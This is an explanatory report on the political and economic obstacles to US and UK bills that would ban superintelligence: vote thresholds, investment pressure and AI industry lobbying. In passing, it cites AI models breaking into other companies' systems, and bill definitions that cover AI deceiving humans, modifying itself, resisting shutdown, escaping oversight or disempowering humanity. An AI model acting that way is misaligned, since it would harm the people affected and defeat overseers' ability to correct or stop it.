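# AI investment, industry lobbying and government ambition as obstacles to banning superintelligence

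## What a superintelligence ban would prohibit and how it could become law

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that prohibits anyone from developing it. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills to ban it. Both bills conflict with the policy of the government in office. They would also restrict an industry that attracts very large investment and spends heavily on politics, and whose shares make up part of many people's savings. Observers disagree about whether a legislature could pass a ban under these pressures and whether the ban would then survive them.

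A ban leaves no lawful way to build the prohibited system, unlike rules on how companies build or use AI, such as testing requirements. A pause stops the development of more capable AI only until stated conditions are met. A proposal can have features of both. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a public petition, asks for a prohibition that would last until the public supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that equals human reasoning without surpassing it.

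Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence have to distinguish it from software that already beats people at one task. In a January 2026 debate at Westminster, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), one speaker recommended using a scale from Google DeepMind to do this. The scale runs from level 1, comparable to an unskilled person, to level 5, better than every human, with separate ratings for narrow and general systems. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman on the narrow scale, and nobody proposes to outlaw it.

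### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. In the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cited recent cases in which AI models had broken into other companies' systems. It also listed promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to halt development if their safeguards fell behind, and accused the companies of racing ahead anyway.

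The bill's definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that meets either one is illegal. One part compares the system with people. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill text sets a higher bar, requiring that a system beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The difference matters because "match" would include AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra, a model the company released on the day of the announcement, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). How much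 existing AI the final wording covers remains in dispute.

The other part of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it compares with human performance. A regulator could use tests to compare models with humans, but it could hardly stage an attempt to disempower humanity, so it would have to infer that ability from lesser ones.

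The bill calls lesser abilities of this sort "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Accounts of their legal effect differ. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems that display them. Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A ban on every model capable of deceiving someone would be much broader than a duty to monitor for deception.

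The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence. It would also immediately pause "advanced AI", which the section-by-section summary defines as AI trained with 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) or more computing operations. The pause has no end date and would lift when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs.

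Once the pause lifted, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development began and obtain final approval before releasing the system to the public. The department, with a board of scientific advisers, would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. People who broke or evaded the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty".

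A US law can do little about laboratories in other countries, so the bill makes a worldwide ban an aim of American foreign policy, to be pursued through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The AI department would work on the agreements with the State Department. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause in the US before any such agreement exists.

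The bill did not yet have a number when Roll Call covered its unveiling. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity. Joey Cappelletti of the Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Not every group worried about AI endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

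If Sanders and Casar's bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and they would have to introduce it again. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives in Congress see the ban as a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates too.

### The UK bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. The version that ControlAI published, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human cognition. Sobel had earlier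 proposed related wording in an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would have let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, and it described systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

By the time a system could defeat the army and the police, a prosecution would come too late. Much of the draft accordingly deals with precursors, of which it has three kinds:

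- **Resources** are measurable inputs, computing power above all. Designated suppliers would keep a register of their customers and the amounts supplied, and any supplier would have to report a suspected offence.
- **Skills** are abilities that signal a system is getting close: breaking into computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, for instance by filtering training data.
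- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft requires ministers to list automated AI research, in which AI systems largely carry out AI development themselves, and pursuing a listed goal would be a crime.

Intentionally developing superintelligence would be an offence. So would reckless work, meaning work that a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped because it carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence. A court would presume such a risk if the work had materially improved one of the precursor skills. Good intentions or compliance with a voluntary code would not be a defence to the intentional offence. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would normally order the destruction of the models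 and equipment involved. The prohibitions would also bind the Crown, meaning the state itself.

The British draft would let the home secretary order a particular developer to stop a particular activity, for up to six months at a time, when a precursor skill approached a dangerous level. It contains no general pause. The home secretary would also have to seek a treaty prohibiting superintelligence worldwide and convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year to discuss it.

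The bill has very little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for new legislation (UK Parliament, 2026). Private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce, very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government declined to back Sobel's bill on the day it was introduced, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

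Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to reconsider and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government still held that the bill was not the right approach. Regulation in general has wider support, with over 125 parliamentarians backing ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, according to Sobel.

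Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the debate on its principle, for Friday 13 November. MPs debate private members' bills in turn on Fridays, and when time runs out, a single MP can postpone any remaining bill by calling "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records MPs doing this to one bill after another, even on uncontroversial subjects such as multi-storey car parks and animal shelters. Ordinary debates are easier to obtain but do not change the law. In October, Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru planned to use one to press for restrictions on superintelligence. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a debate led by Lake the following month.

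### The votes a ban would need in Congress

An American bill has to get past several veto points, which are stages at which someone can stop it. The first is committee, where the chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills never get out of committee. A bill that creates a department, sets criminal penalties and directs foreign policy would probably be sent to more than one. In the House of Representatives, 218 of the 435 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, but members seldom defy their leaders by doing so.

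Democrats won both houses by wide margins in the November 2026 elections and will choose the committee chairs from January 2027. That ends the Republican majority Cappelletti was considering in September. But a minority of senators can still prolong debate on a bill indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. The Senate can pass certain budget measures by simple majority, but only provisions that change spending or revenue qualify, and a criminal prohibition would not. A sufficiently determined majority could abolish the filibuster for all legislation, though past majorities have removed it for nominations but kept it for bills.

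After Congress passes a bill, the president can sign or veto it. Donald Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, told the UN General Assembly in September that the US would not accept a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He has also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins the race with China. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

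Democrats and allied independents need at least 51 seats to control the Senate, because a Republican vice president breaks ties. The 51-seat column below therefore shows the most Republican votes a ban could need at each step if the Democrats control the chamber and stay united. Each additional seat they hold lowers that number by one.

| Step in the Senate | Votes needed | Republicans needed with 51 Democrats | With 53 | With 55 | With 57 |
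|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End debate on a bill | 60 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Approve a treaty | 67 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

In the House, a Democratic majority can pass a bill alone. To override a veto, it would need 72 Republican votes if it held the minimum of 218 seats, or 50 if it held 240. One more Republican vote would be needed for each Democrat who opposed the ban, and some probably would, since the bill comes from the party's progressive wing.

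Because Trump opposes a ban, it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Under a president willing to sign it, the House could pass it on Democratic votes, and the hard part would be finding the last few of the 60 votes needed in the Senate. This is why the 2028 election matters so much to the bill's supporters.

A ban could also take the form of a treaty. The president negotiates it, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and the House has no vote. No majority in Congress can make an unwilling president conclude a treaty. The president could instead submit an agreement to both houses as ordinary legislation, in which case the Senate's 60-vote rule would apply rather than the two-thirds requirement. Either way, Congress would have to pass a law before anyone could be imprisoned for breaking the ban.

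In Britain, the government largely decides whether a bill becomes law. It normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, which passes bills by simple majority with no filibuster. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them for good, and the monarch's assent is a formality. A treaty needs no supermajority either. If Burnham's government adopted Sobel's bill as its own and its MPs stayed loyal, the bill could become law within months. Without the government's support, the bill would fail, however many people signed a letter in favour of a ban.

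### Passing a ban and keeping it

Institutions that make a ban hard to pass can also make it hard to repeal. Repealing an American statute takes another statute, which has to clear the same veto points, so forty-one senators could block repeal even if a majority supported it. In Britain, the next government could repeal a ban as easily as its predecessor had enacted it. A ban made by treaty could be easier for the United States to abandon than one made by statute, since American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate.

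A government can also weaken a law without repealing it. The Sanders–Casar bill depends on a department that needs a budget every year and a secretary whom the president nominates. A president friendly to the industry could end the pause by having the department write lenient rules and grant charters freely. Leaving posts empty would prolong the pause, because the department must be fully staffed before the pause can end. Much of the British draft also depends on regulations that the home secretary would write.

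Money can affect both stages. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI are mainly data centers, chips and power equipment. Governments want the growth, jobs and tax revenue it brings, and may hesitate to endanger it even if no company asks them to. Political scientists call this influence structural power. Instrumental power is the influence business gains through deliberate political action. One form is lobbying, in which companies or their representatives contact legislators and officials directly to shape a law. Another is campaign spending, much of which in the United States flows through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

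The vote thresholds affect how many legislators such influence has to reach. Opponents can block a ban in the Senate if 41 senators refuse to end debate. If the president is willing to veto the ban, they need only 34 senators or 146 members of the House to prevent an override. Once a ban is in force, companies that want it repealed have to assemble the majorities to do so, unless they can persuade the executive branch to stop enforcing it.

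## The view that no government will give up the investment

Structural power could defeat a ban on superintelligence even if no company lobbied against it. AI investment has supplied much of America's recent economic growth, and companies would cut that investment if Congress outlawed the systems they hope to build. Two American social scientists, Charles Lindblom and Fred Block, did much to develop the theory of structural power.

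### Lindblom and Block on structural power

In *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007), Farrelly explains that Lindblom's 1982 article "The Market as Prison" starts from the fact that a government has to induce people to invest, hire workers or lower their prices, because it cannot compel them. When a reform makes investment less attractive, businesses invest less, and unemployment or slow growth follows automatically. Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight, which some voters would like but no party tries, because the job losses would outweigh the benefit. Lindblom thought markets repress change in this way but do not stop it completely.

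A ban is a prohibition, and governments can enforce prohibitions. What they cannot do is make investors put the same money into something else.

Block had worked out the mechanism in more detail in a 1977 essay, "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule", reprinted in *Revising state theory* (Block, 1987). He was arguing with fellow Marxists who thought that business owners consciously directed the state. In Block's account, owners mostly know their own immediate interests, and officials protect the economy for their own reasons. A shrinking economy reduces a government's tax revenue, makes it harder to borrow, and weakens public support. Since private investors largely decide how much economic activity there is, they hold a collective "veto" over policy without having to coordinate.

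The veto works through what Block calls business confidence, the sum of every firm's judgment about whether the political climate is good for profits. He traces what happens when a reforming government of the left wins an election, drawing on cases such as Chile under Salvador Allende:

1. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the country's currency.
2. The government either drops its program or presses on, in which case prices rise and capital leaves the country.
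3. The government imposes controls on prices, imports and currency exchange to protect itself.
4. Domestic firms, alarmed by the controls, stop investing. Unemployment rises and goods run short.
5. The government loses its popularity and then office, through an election, defections in parliament or a coup.

Each investor is only avoiding a loss, so Block considered conspiracies against such governments unnecessary. He called direct influence through donations and lobbying "the icing on the cake".

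He thought governments would accept some reforms. Officials under popular pressure weigh the damage to business confidence against the risk of unrest if they refuse and the powers they would gain from reform. They tend to settle on the concession that offends business least. For AI, that suggests mild regulation instead of a ban. The British government's preference for narrower measures over Alex Sobel's bill fits this pattern, but a government that thought the danger smaller than Sobel does would have done the same.

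### From the announcement of a ban to a lost election

The mechanism Lindblom and Block described applies to AI, though neither was writing about it. It would start when a ban looked likely to pass, well before the ban took effect. Companies are building data centers for models that do not exist yet. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that investment on this scale depends on the assumption that AI will keep getting more capable. A credible ban would remove that assumption, and companies would cancel or postpone projects. Construction workers would be affected early, because the jobs the boom has created so far are overwhelmingly in construction (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*).

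Share prices would react to a ban sooner than construction would. A small example came on 14 September 2026, when AI stocks fell after leading AI executives called for the industry to slow down. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reported that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, closed down 3.3%, AMD fell 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5%. The wider market moved much less, with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index down 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

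Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose that day. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors were starting to separate companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. This complicates the idea that a ban would bring down the whole market. It would do little to reassure a government, though, because builders and chipmakers lose the money Microsoft saves by not building a data center. The September falls also followed a voluntary appeal, so they may be a poor guide to how investors would respond to a ban with prison sentences, which is a much stronger measure.

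Households that own shares spend less when prices fall. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, estimates that losing $10 trillion of share wealth would reduce consumer spending by about 0.65% of GDP. That would be a heavy drag, but probably not enough to push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. The economy would not be otherwise healthy if data center construction were collapsing at the same time.

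The last step is the election, which House members face every two years, so a downturn that began when a ban passed could easily still be under way at the next one. Most of the time this sequence would never begin, because officials would foresee it and not pursue a ban.

The theory is hard to test because a legislature that drops a ban for fear of losing investment looks the same as one that drops it because members doubt the danger. The best evidence is what officials and their advisers say about their reasons.

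### Who makes the argument

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, has made the economic case openly. In November 2025 he said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". When some people took this as a plea for government money, he replied that he opposed a bailout and did not think the industry needed one, according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that he warned at Davos in January 2026 that a "fit of pessimism" could make America lose the AI race, and gave Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data center construction as an example.

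In May, after leaving the government, Sacks wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He conceded that AI polls badly but said economic growth is popular. This is close to Block's theory, put in a politician's terms. Voters may dislike AI and still punish whoever takes away the growth.

Sacks also wrote that AI had provided 75% of GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026. Bove finds official figures roughly in line with this. Spending on information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2% total growth, though those categories include much besides AI. Without that contribution, the economy would still have grown by about 0.5%. A fall in investment would be worse than no contribution, because it would subtract from GDP.

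Trump has promised voters a share of the gains. In a social media post reported in TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*, he wrote that communities that accepted data centers would have "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place", and that the only reason to refuse them was wanting to end up "backwards and poor".

Trump's other argument is the race with China. In his UN speech, he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and would stay ahead. Roll Call reported that he also said he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on, because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", so in his usage a ban on superintelligence would be a ban on AI.

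The competitive argument and the investment argument need different answers. A treaty that also bound China would remove the fear of falling behind, but it would not help the builders, chipmakers and shareholders who had counted on the spending. A president who could not run again might accept a downturn but still refuse to let China get ahead.

People outside government with quite different hopes for AI see the same obstacle to a ban. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, which opposes a ban, likens the proposal to asking oil companies to give up drilling in an energy crisis and describes the pursuit of superintelligence as a core driver of economic and national power. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, says that AI companies have made "vast proportions of the economy dependent on their success".

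Some people who would welcome a ban have regretfully concluded that they will not get one. They compare the task to stopping the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, and consider it harder because AI offers private profit as well as military power. Leaders who think their country is in decline may also see AI as their one chance to reverse it.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraint, is less pessimistic but concedes much of the argument. He expects the most visible drawbacks of restraint to grow as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI. He considers this dependence difficult to reverse but the companies' political influence reversible. If he is right, limits on lobbying and campaign money would leave the dependence, the harder part of the problem, in place.

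### Four assumptions behind the argument

The argument assumes that:

- the economic stake in AI is large;
- a ban would destroy most of it;
- voters would blame the government for the loss;
- officials would weigh a loss before the next election above a catastrophe that experts dispute.

Few people deny that the investment at stake is large, though estimates differ. The claim that a ban would destroy most of it is much easier to challenge. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, supports a ban but argues that the law could be narrow. People could keep using today's chatbots and integrating them into the economy, and would mainly notice that ChatGPT changed less often. Barnett also wants any restraint to leave existing systems running, partly because that would make it politically easier.

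How far this answers the argument depends on what investors are paying for and on which bill passes. A company that expects to recover the cost of its data centers by selling present-day AI would lose little, but one counting on systems able to replace most human workers could lose nearly everything. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would stop even a company with no interest in superintelligence from training its next large model. Sobel's bill has no such pause and would probably frighten investors less, though it makes reckless development an offense, which might still deter some work.

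A ban on superintelligence also differs from the cases Block had in mind, such as price and currency controls, which alarm every business in the country. It would directly affect one industry and its suppliers, and a bank or a farm equipment maker has no obvious reason to stop investing because of it. A ban would cause a general loss of confidence only if AI were so large that its decline dragged down other sectors, or if investors suspected that more prohibitions were coming.

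It is also uncertain whether voters would blame the government. People notice losing a job or part of their pension more readily than they notice avoiding a catastrophe. But many voters have not noticed much benefit from the boom. The American economy added only 156,000 jobs in 2025, according to Bove, and local gains from a large data center shrink once the builders leave. TechRadar reports that tax exemptions for data centers have cost several states billions in revenue. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, once promoted data centers but now says they "got the backlash they deserve", which suggests that he does not need the investment above all else.

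The remaining assumption, about how officials weigh near and distant harms, is the hardest to settle in advance. A legislator who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million would be foolish to risk a recession to prevent it, while one who puts it at one in ten might accept a severe recession. Structural power can explain why officials would rather not examine the question closely, but it does not determine what they would conclude if they did.

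### The 2020 lockdowns

Governments sometimes accept enormous losses to avoid a danger. In the spring of 2020, elected governments of the left and right closed shops, schools and restaurants to slow the spread of Covid-19. Unemployment in the United States rose to nearly 15%. That governments imposed the lockdowns anyway is evidence that investors do not hold a veto over policy.

Block's essay contains a reply, which is that the veto fails during wars, major depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a big war, governments control the movement of capital, military production replaces private investment, and businesses are afraid to appear unpatriotic. Much of this was true of the pandemic. Governments borrowed heavily to replace lost incomes, and so many countries shut down at once that capital had few places to go. When Jacobin republished the essay, *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, in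 April 2020, it stressed in its summary that only exceptional circumstances loosen the constraint.

A ban on superintelligence would lack several of these conditions. In 2020 people could see hospitals filling up, and many were already staying at home, so part of the economic loss would have come without a government order. Officials also presented the closures as temporary. Superintelligence does not exist yet, experts disagree about how dangerous it would be, and a ban would have no end date. Investment could also move abroad unless other countries joined.

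On the other hand, a ban would close far less of the economy than the lockdowns did, and a government could compensate workers and firms as governments did then. The lockdowns therefore narrow the argument to the claim that governments will not give up the investment until the danger is about as plain as the pandemic's was in 2020.

By Block's reasoning, a crash in AI investment could also weaken the veto, since officials would have less investment left to lose. He warned that the veto returns as the economy recovers, and that businesses then campaign to undo what the government did in the emergency.

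Supporters of a ban see a risk in waiting for an emergency. Barnett argues that AI development has no clear points of no return, so governments may recognize a threshold only after crossing it. Most governments acted against a virus only after it had killed thousands of people, and they could still slow its spread. They might be unable to recover from a similar delay with an AI system that can resist attempts to shut it down.

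## The view that concentrated money blocks what voters want

Many critics of the AI industry think Congress fails to regulate AI mainly because companies use instrumental power, meaning lobbying and campaign spending, to prevent it. If the critics are right, the industry has to keep lobbying and spending to hold off regulation, and its opponents could beat it.

The best argument for this view is that Congress has not passed even inexpensive AI rules. Fear of losing investment might explain why legislators are reluctant to ban superintelligence, but requiring companies to test models or report accidents would cost the economy very little. Yet *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) points out that Congress had not meaningfully regulated AI by early 2026, despite years of polls favoring regulation. Party deadlock could also account for this. Two economic theories explain how a few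 companies could prevail over a majority of voters even without deadlock.

### Olson's logic of collective action

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest often do nothing to advance it, because each would rather leave the work to the others.

Suppose a rule would cost five firms $10 billion each and benefit 200 million people by $500 each. It would cost $50 billion and yield $100 billion, twice as much. But compare what a member of the public and a firm would gain from campaigning:

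- **A member of the public** gives $50 to support the rule. Suppose, generously, that this raises the rule's chance of passing by one in a million. The gift is then worth a twentieth of a cent to the giver, who would receive the $500 anyway if other people's efforts succeeded.
- **A firm** spends $50 million to oppose the rule. If this lowers the chance of passage by one percentage point, the firm saves $100 million on average. That is worth doing even if the other four firms contribute nothing.

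If 200 million people each gave $5, they would raise $1 billion and easily outspend the firms. But nobody can make that many people contribute, whereas five firms can quickly see which of them hasn't paid.

In small groups, the members with the most at stake tend to bear a disproportionate share of the costs, a pattern that Olson (2008), in *collective action*, called the "exploitation of the great by the small". AI campaign money fits this pattern fairly well. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports candidates friendly to the industry, raised nearly all of its first $75 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the family of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to figures in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026).

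Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* explains that Olson's theory, often reduced to the slogan in that title, is mainly about how any group persuades its members to pay. Even ten thousand small firms with a lot to lose would struggle to do this. Large groups that succeed usually do so by offering members-only benefits, such as insurance or professional training, and lobbying on the side. Existing organizations can also take up a new cause. In April 2026, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) announced that parents', environmental, AI safety and watchdog groups were jointly asking members of Congress to disavow support from AI super PACs.

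### Where Olson's theory fits superintelligence badly

In the example, the firms bear the costs and other people get the benefits. But the AI companies' owners and executives have a personal interest in a ban, because if superintelligence killed everyone, it would kill them too. A factory owner who pollutes a distant river has no such interest in clean water.

Owners may not support a ban even though they share the danger. An owner who would lose $1 billion from a ban has to think the reduction in risk is worth more than that, and someone who thinks the risk is tiny will not. Even a worried owner gains little safety by stopping alone, because competitors would carry on. The companies therefore also face Olson's collective action problem. A ban that bound all of them would solve it, so an executive could sincerely want a ban while racing to build superintelligence.

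The public's stake in the example should also be larger. Suppose a ban reduced each person's chance of dying by one in a thousand, and each person valued this at $10,000. For 200 million people the benefit would be $2 trillion, but the $50 donation would still be worth only one cent to the donor. Larger stakes alone do not remove the temptation to leave the work to others. Most of the people a ban would protect live outside the United States and cannot vote for Congress.

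The costs of a ban are less concentrated than the example suggests, since builders, chipmakers and millions of savers would share them. AI companies also disagree about policy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Public First, a super PAC network that favors tighter rules than its rival, Leading the Future. Public First's donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the two networks have spent millions against each other.

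### Stigler's theory of regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, used Olson's idea in 1971 to explain whom regulation serves. He treated regulation as something that industries want and politicians supply. An industry can offer politicians votes, campaign money and jobs after they leave office. Consumers usually lose because they are numerous, poorly informed and unorganized (ProMarket, 2021). Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Economists call this regulatory capture, though Stigler's article never used the phrase (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*).

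An industry may want regulation because expensive rules keep out competitors. The economist Sam Peltzman thinks this can happen even when a rule improves safety (summarized in Conversable Economist, 2022). Large drug companies can afford the trials the Food and Drug Administration requires much more easily than small ones can. After Congress tightened bank regulation in 2010, many smaller banks closed.

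The charters in Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill could have a similar effect. OpenAI or Google could hire hundreds of people to prepare an application, while a startup might give up. If Stigler's theory is right, the leading companies will therefore probably accept licensing and fight over its terms. The theory also fits their interest in preemption, a single federal rule that blocks state laws, especially if they can help write it.

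Stigler's theory fits a ban on superintelligence badly, because the industry cannot rewrite the details of a ban to its own advantage. Companies that sell narrower AI might benefit, but those trying to build superintelligence would lose the product they are working toward. The theory applies better to what could happen after a ban, when companies would have strong reason to influence the department that enforces it.

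Stigler also overstated his case, as ProMarket acknowledges in another retrospective. A few months before his article appeared, Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut emissions by about 90%. The law benefited the general public over the industry's objections, and only one member of either house voted against it when it first passed. A wealthy, organized industry can therefore lose badly when the public is paying attention.

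### How a super PAC can win without spending

A super PAC with a large reserve may influence candidates before it buys any advertisements, because they know it could fund a campaign against them. Cryptocurrency companies used this approach in 2024, building up a large fund to punish candidates who wanted strict rules and reward friendly ones in both parties. Cooper (2026) summed up their approach as "just buy the government". Their best-known target was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and lost his seat that year. Ohio was moving toward the Republicans anyway, but a column on a League of Women Voters site argues that Brown's colleagues noticed what the industry had done.

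Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* recounts how Leading the Future took the same approach with some of the same people. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes AI super PACs as spending to punish lawmakers who push state rules. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

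Suppose a super PAC has $30 million and needs $10 million to damage one legislator, so it can afford three targets. If only three legislators sponsor a bill it dislikes, it can target all of them. If 30 do, each has a one-in-ten chance of being targeted. If every legislator would accept that risk but nothing higher, 30 would sponsor the bill together, but none would want to be among the first three. Whether the money stops the bill therefore depends on whether its supporters can come forward at the same time.

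This makes influence very hard to measure. If the threat works, nobody sponsors the bill and the super PAC spends nothing. If it fails, 30 legislators sponsor the bill and the super PAC spends $30 million. A researcher who compared the two cases would find more spending where the bill had more support, and might conclude that the money had no effect or backfired.

Many of the advertisements do not mention AI, so they reveal little about the purpose of the spending. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Viewers learned nothing about AI policy from either, but other politicians could still work out why the candidate had received help. Payments can also be hard to trace. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center,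 which works on campaign finance law, filed a complaint accusing two of Leading the Future's affiliates of hiding their spending behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

Researchers could compare retiring members of Congress with similar colleagues who are seeking reelection. If fear of attack keeps members quiet, the retirees should be more willing to sponsor strict bills. The comparison would be imperfect, since retirees may be hoping for jobs in the industry.

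Deterrence is also easy to read into almost any evidence. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October 2026. Campaign finance observers told him that the companies had realized how unpopular AI was, but someone who believed in deterrence could reply that the threat had already worked. A legislator's silence isn't proof of deterrence by itself either, because many legislators do not want a ban. And a reserve of unspent money deters candidates only while they expect the advertisements to hurt them, whereas a candidate might welcome the attack if voters resent AI money enough.

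### Sanders, Public Citizen and the Campaign Legal Center

Sanders has made this argument repeatedly. In a spring 2026 newspaper article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he wrote that Congress had done nothing meaningful about AI because the industry had spent more than $185 million to keep it from acting.

Sanders returned to the subject on the Senate floor on 2 December. He pointed to the votes against data centers in November and urged Congress to find the courage to resist campaign contributions and lobbying from "Big Tech oligarchs" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He also called AI a national emergency, but this had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare one. His bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared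 AI a national emergency*). He intends to bring it back in January, but he is in line to chair a different committee.

Claypool, research director of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, writes that industries use super PACs to "discipline" lawmakers, and that the fear this creates lets corporate power thrive. Tanglis and O'Grady, writing for the same group, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. They conclude that this surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled" federal regulation.

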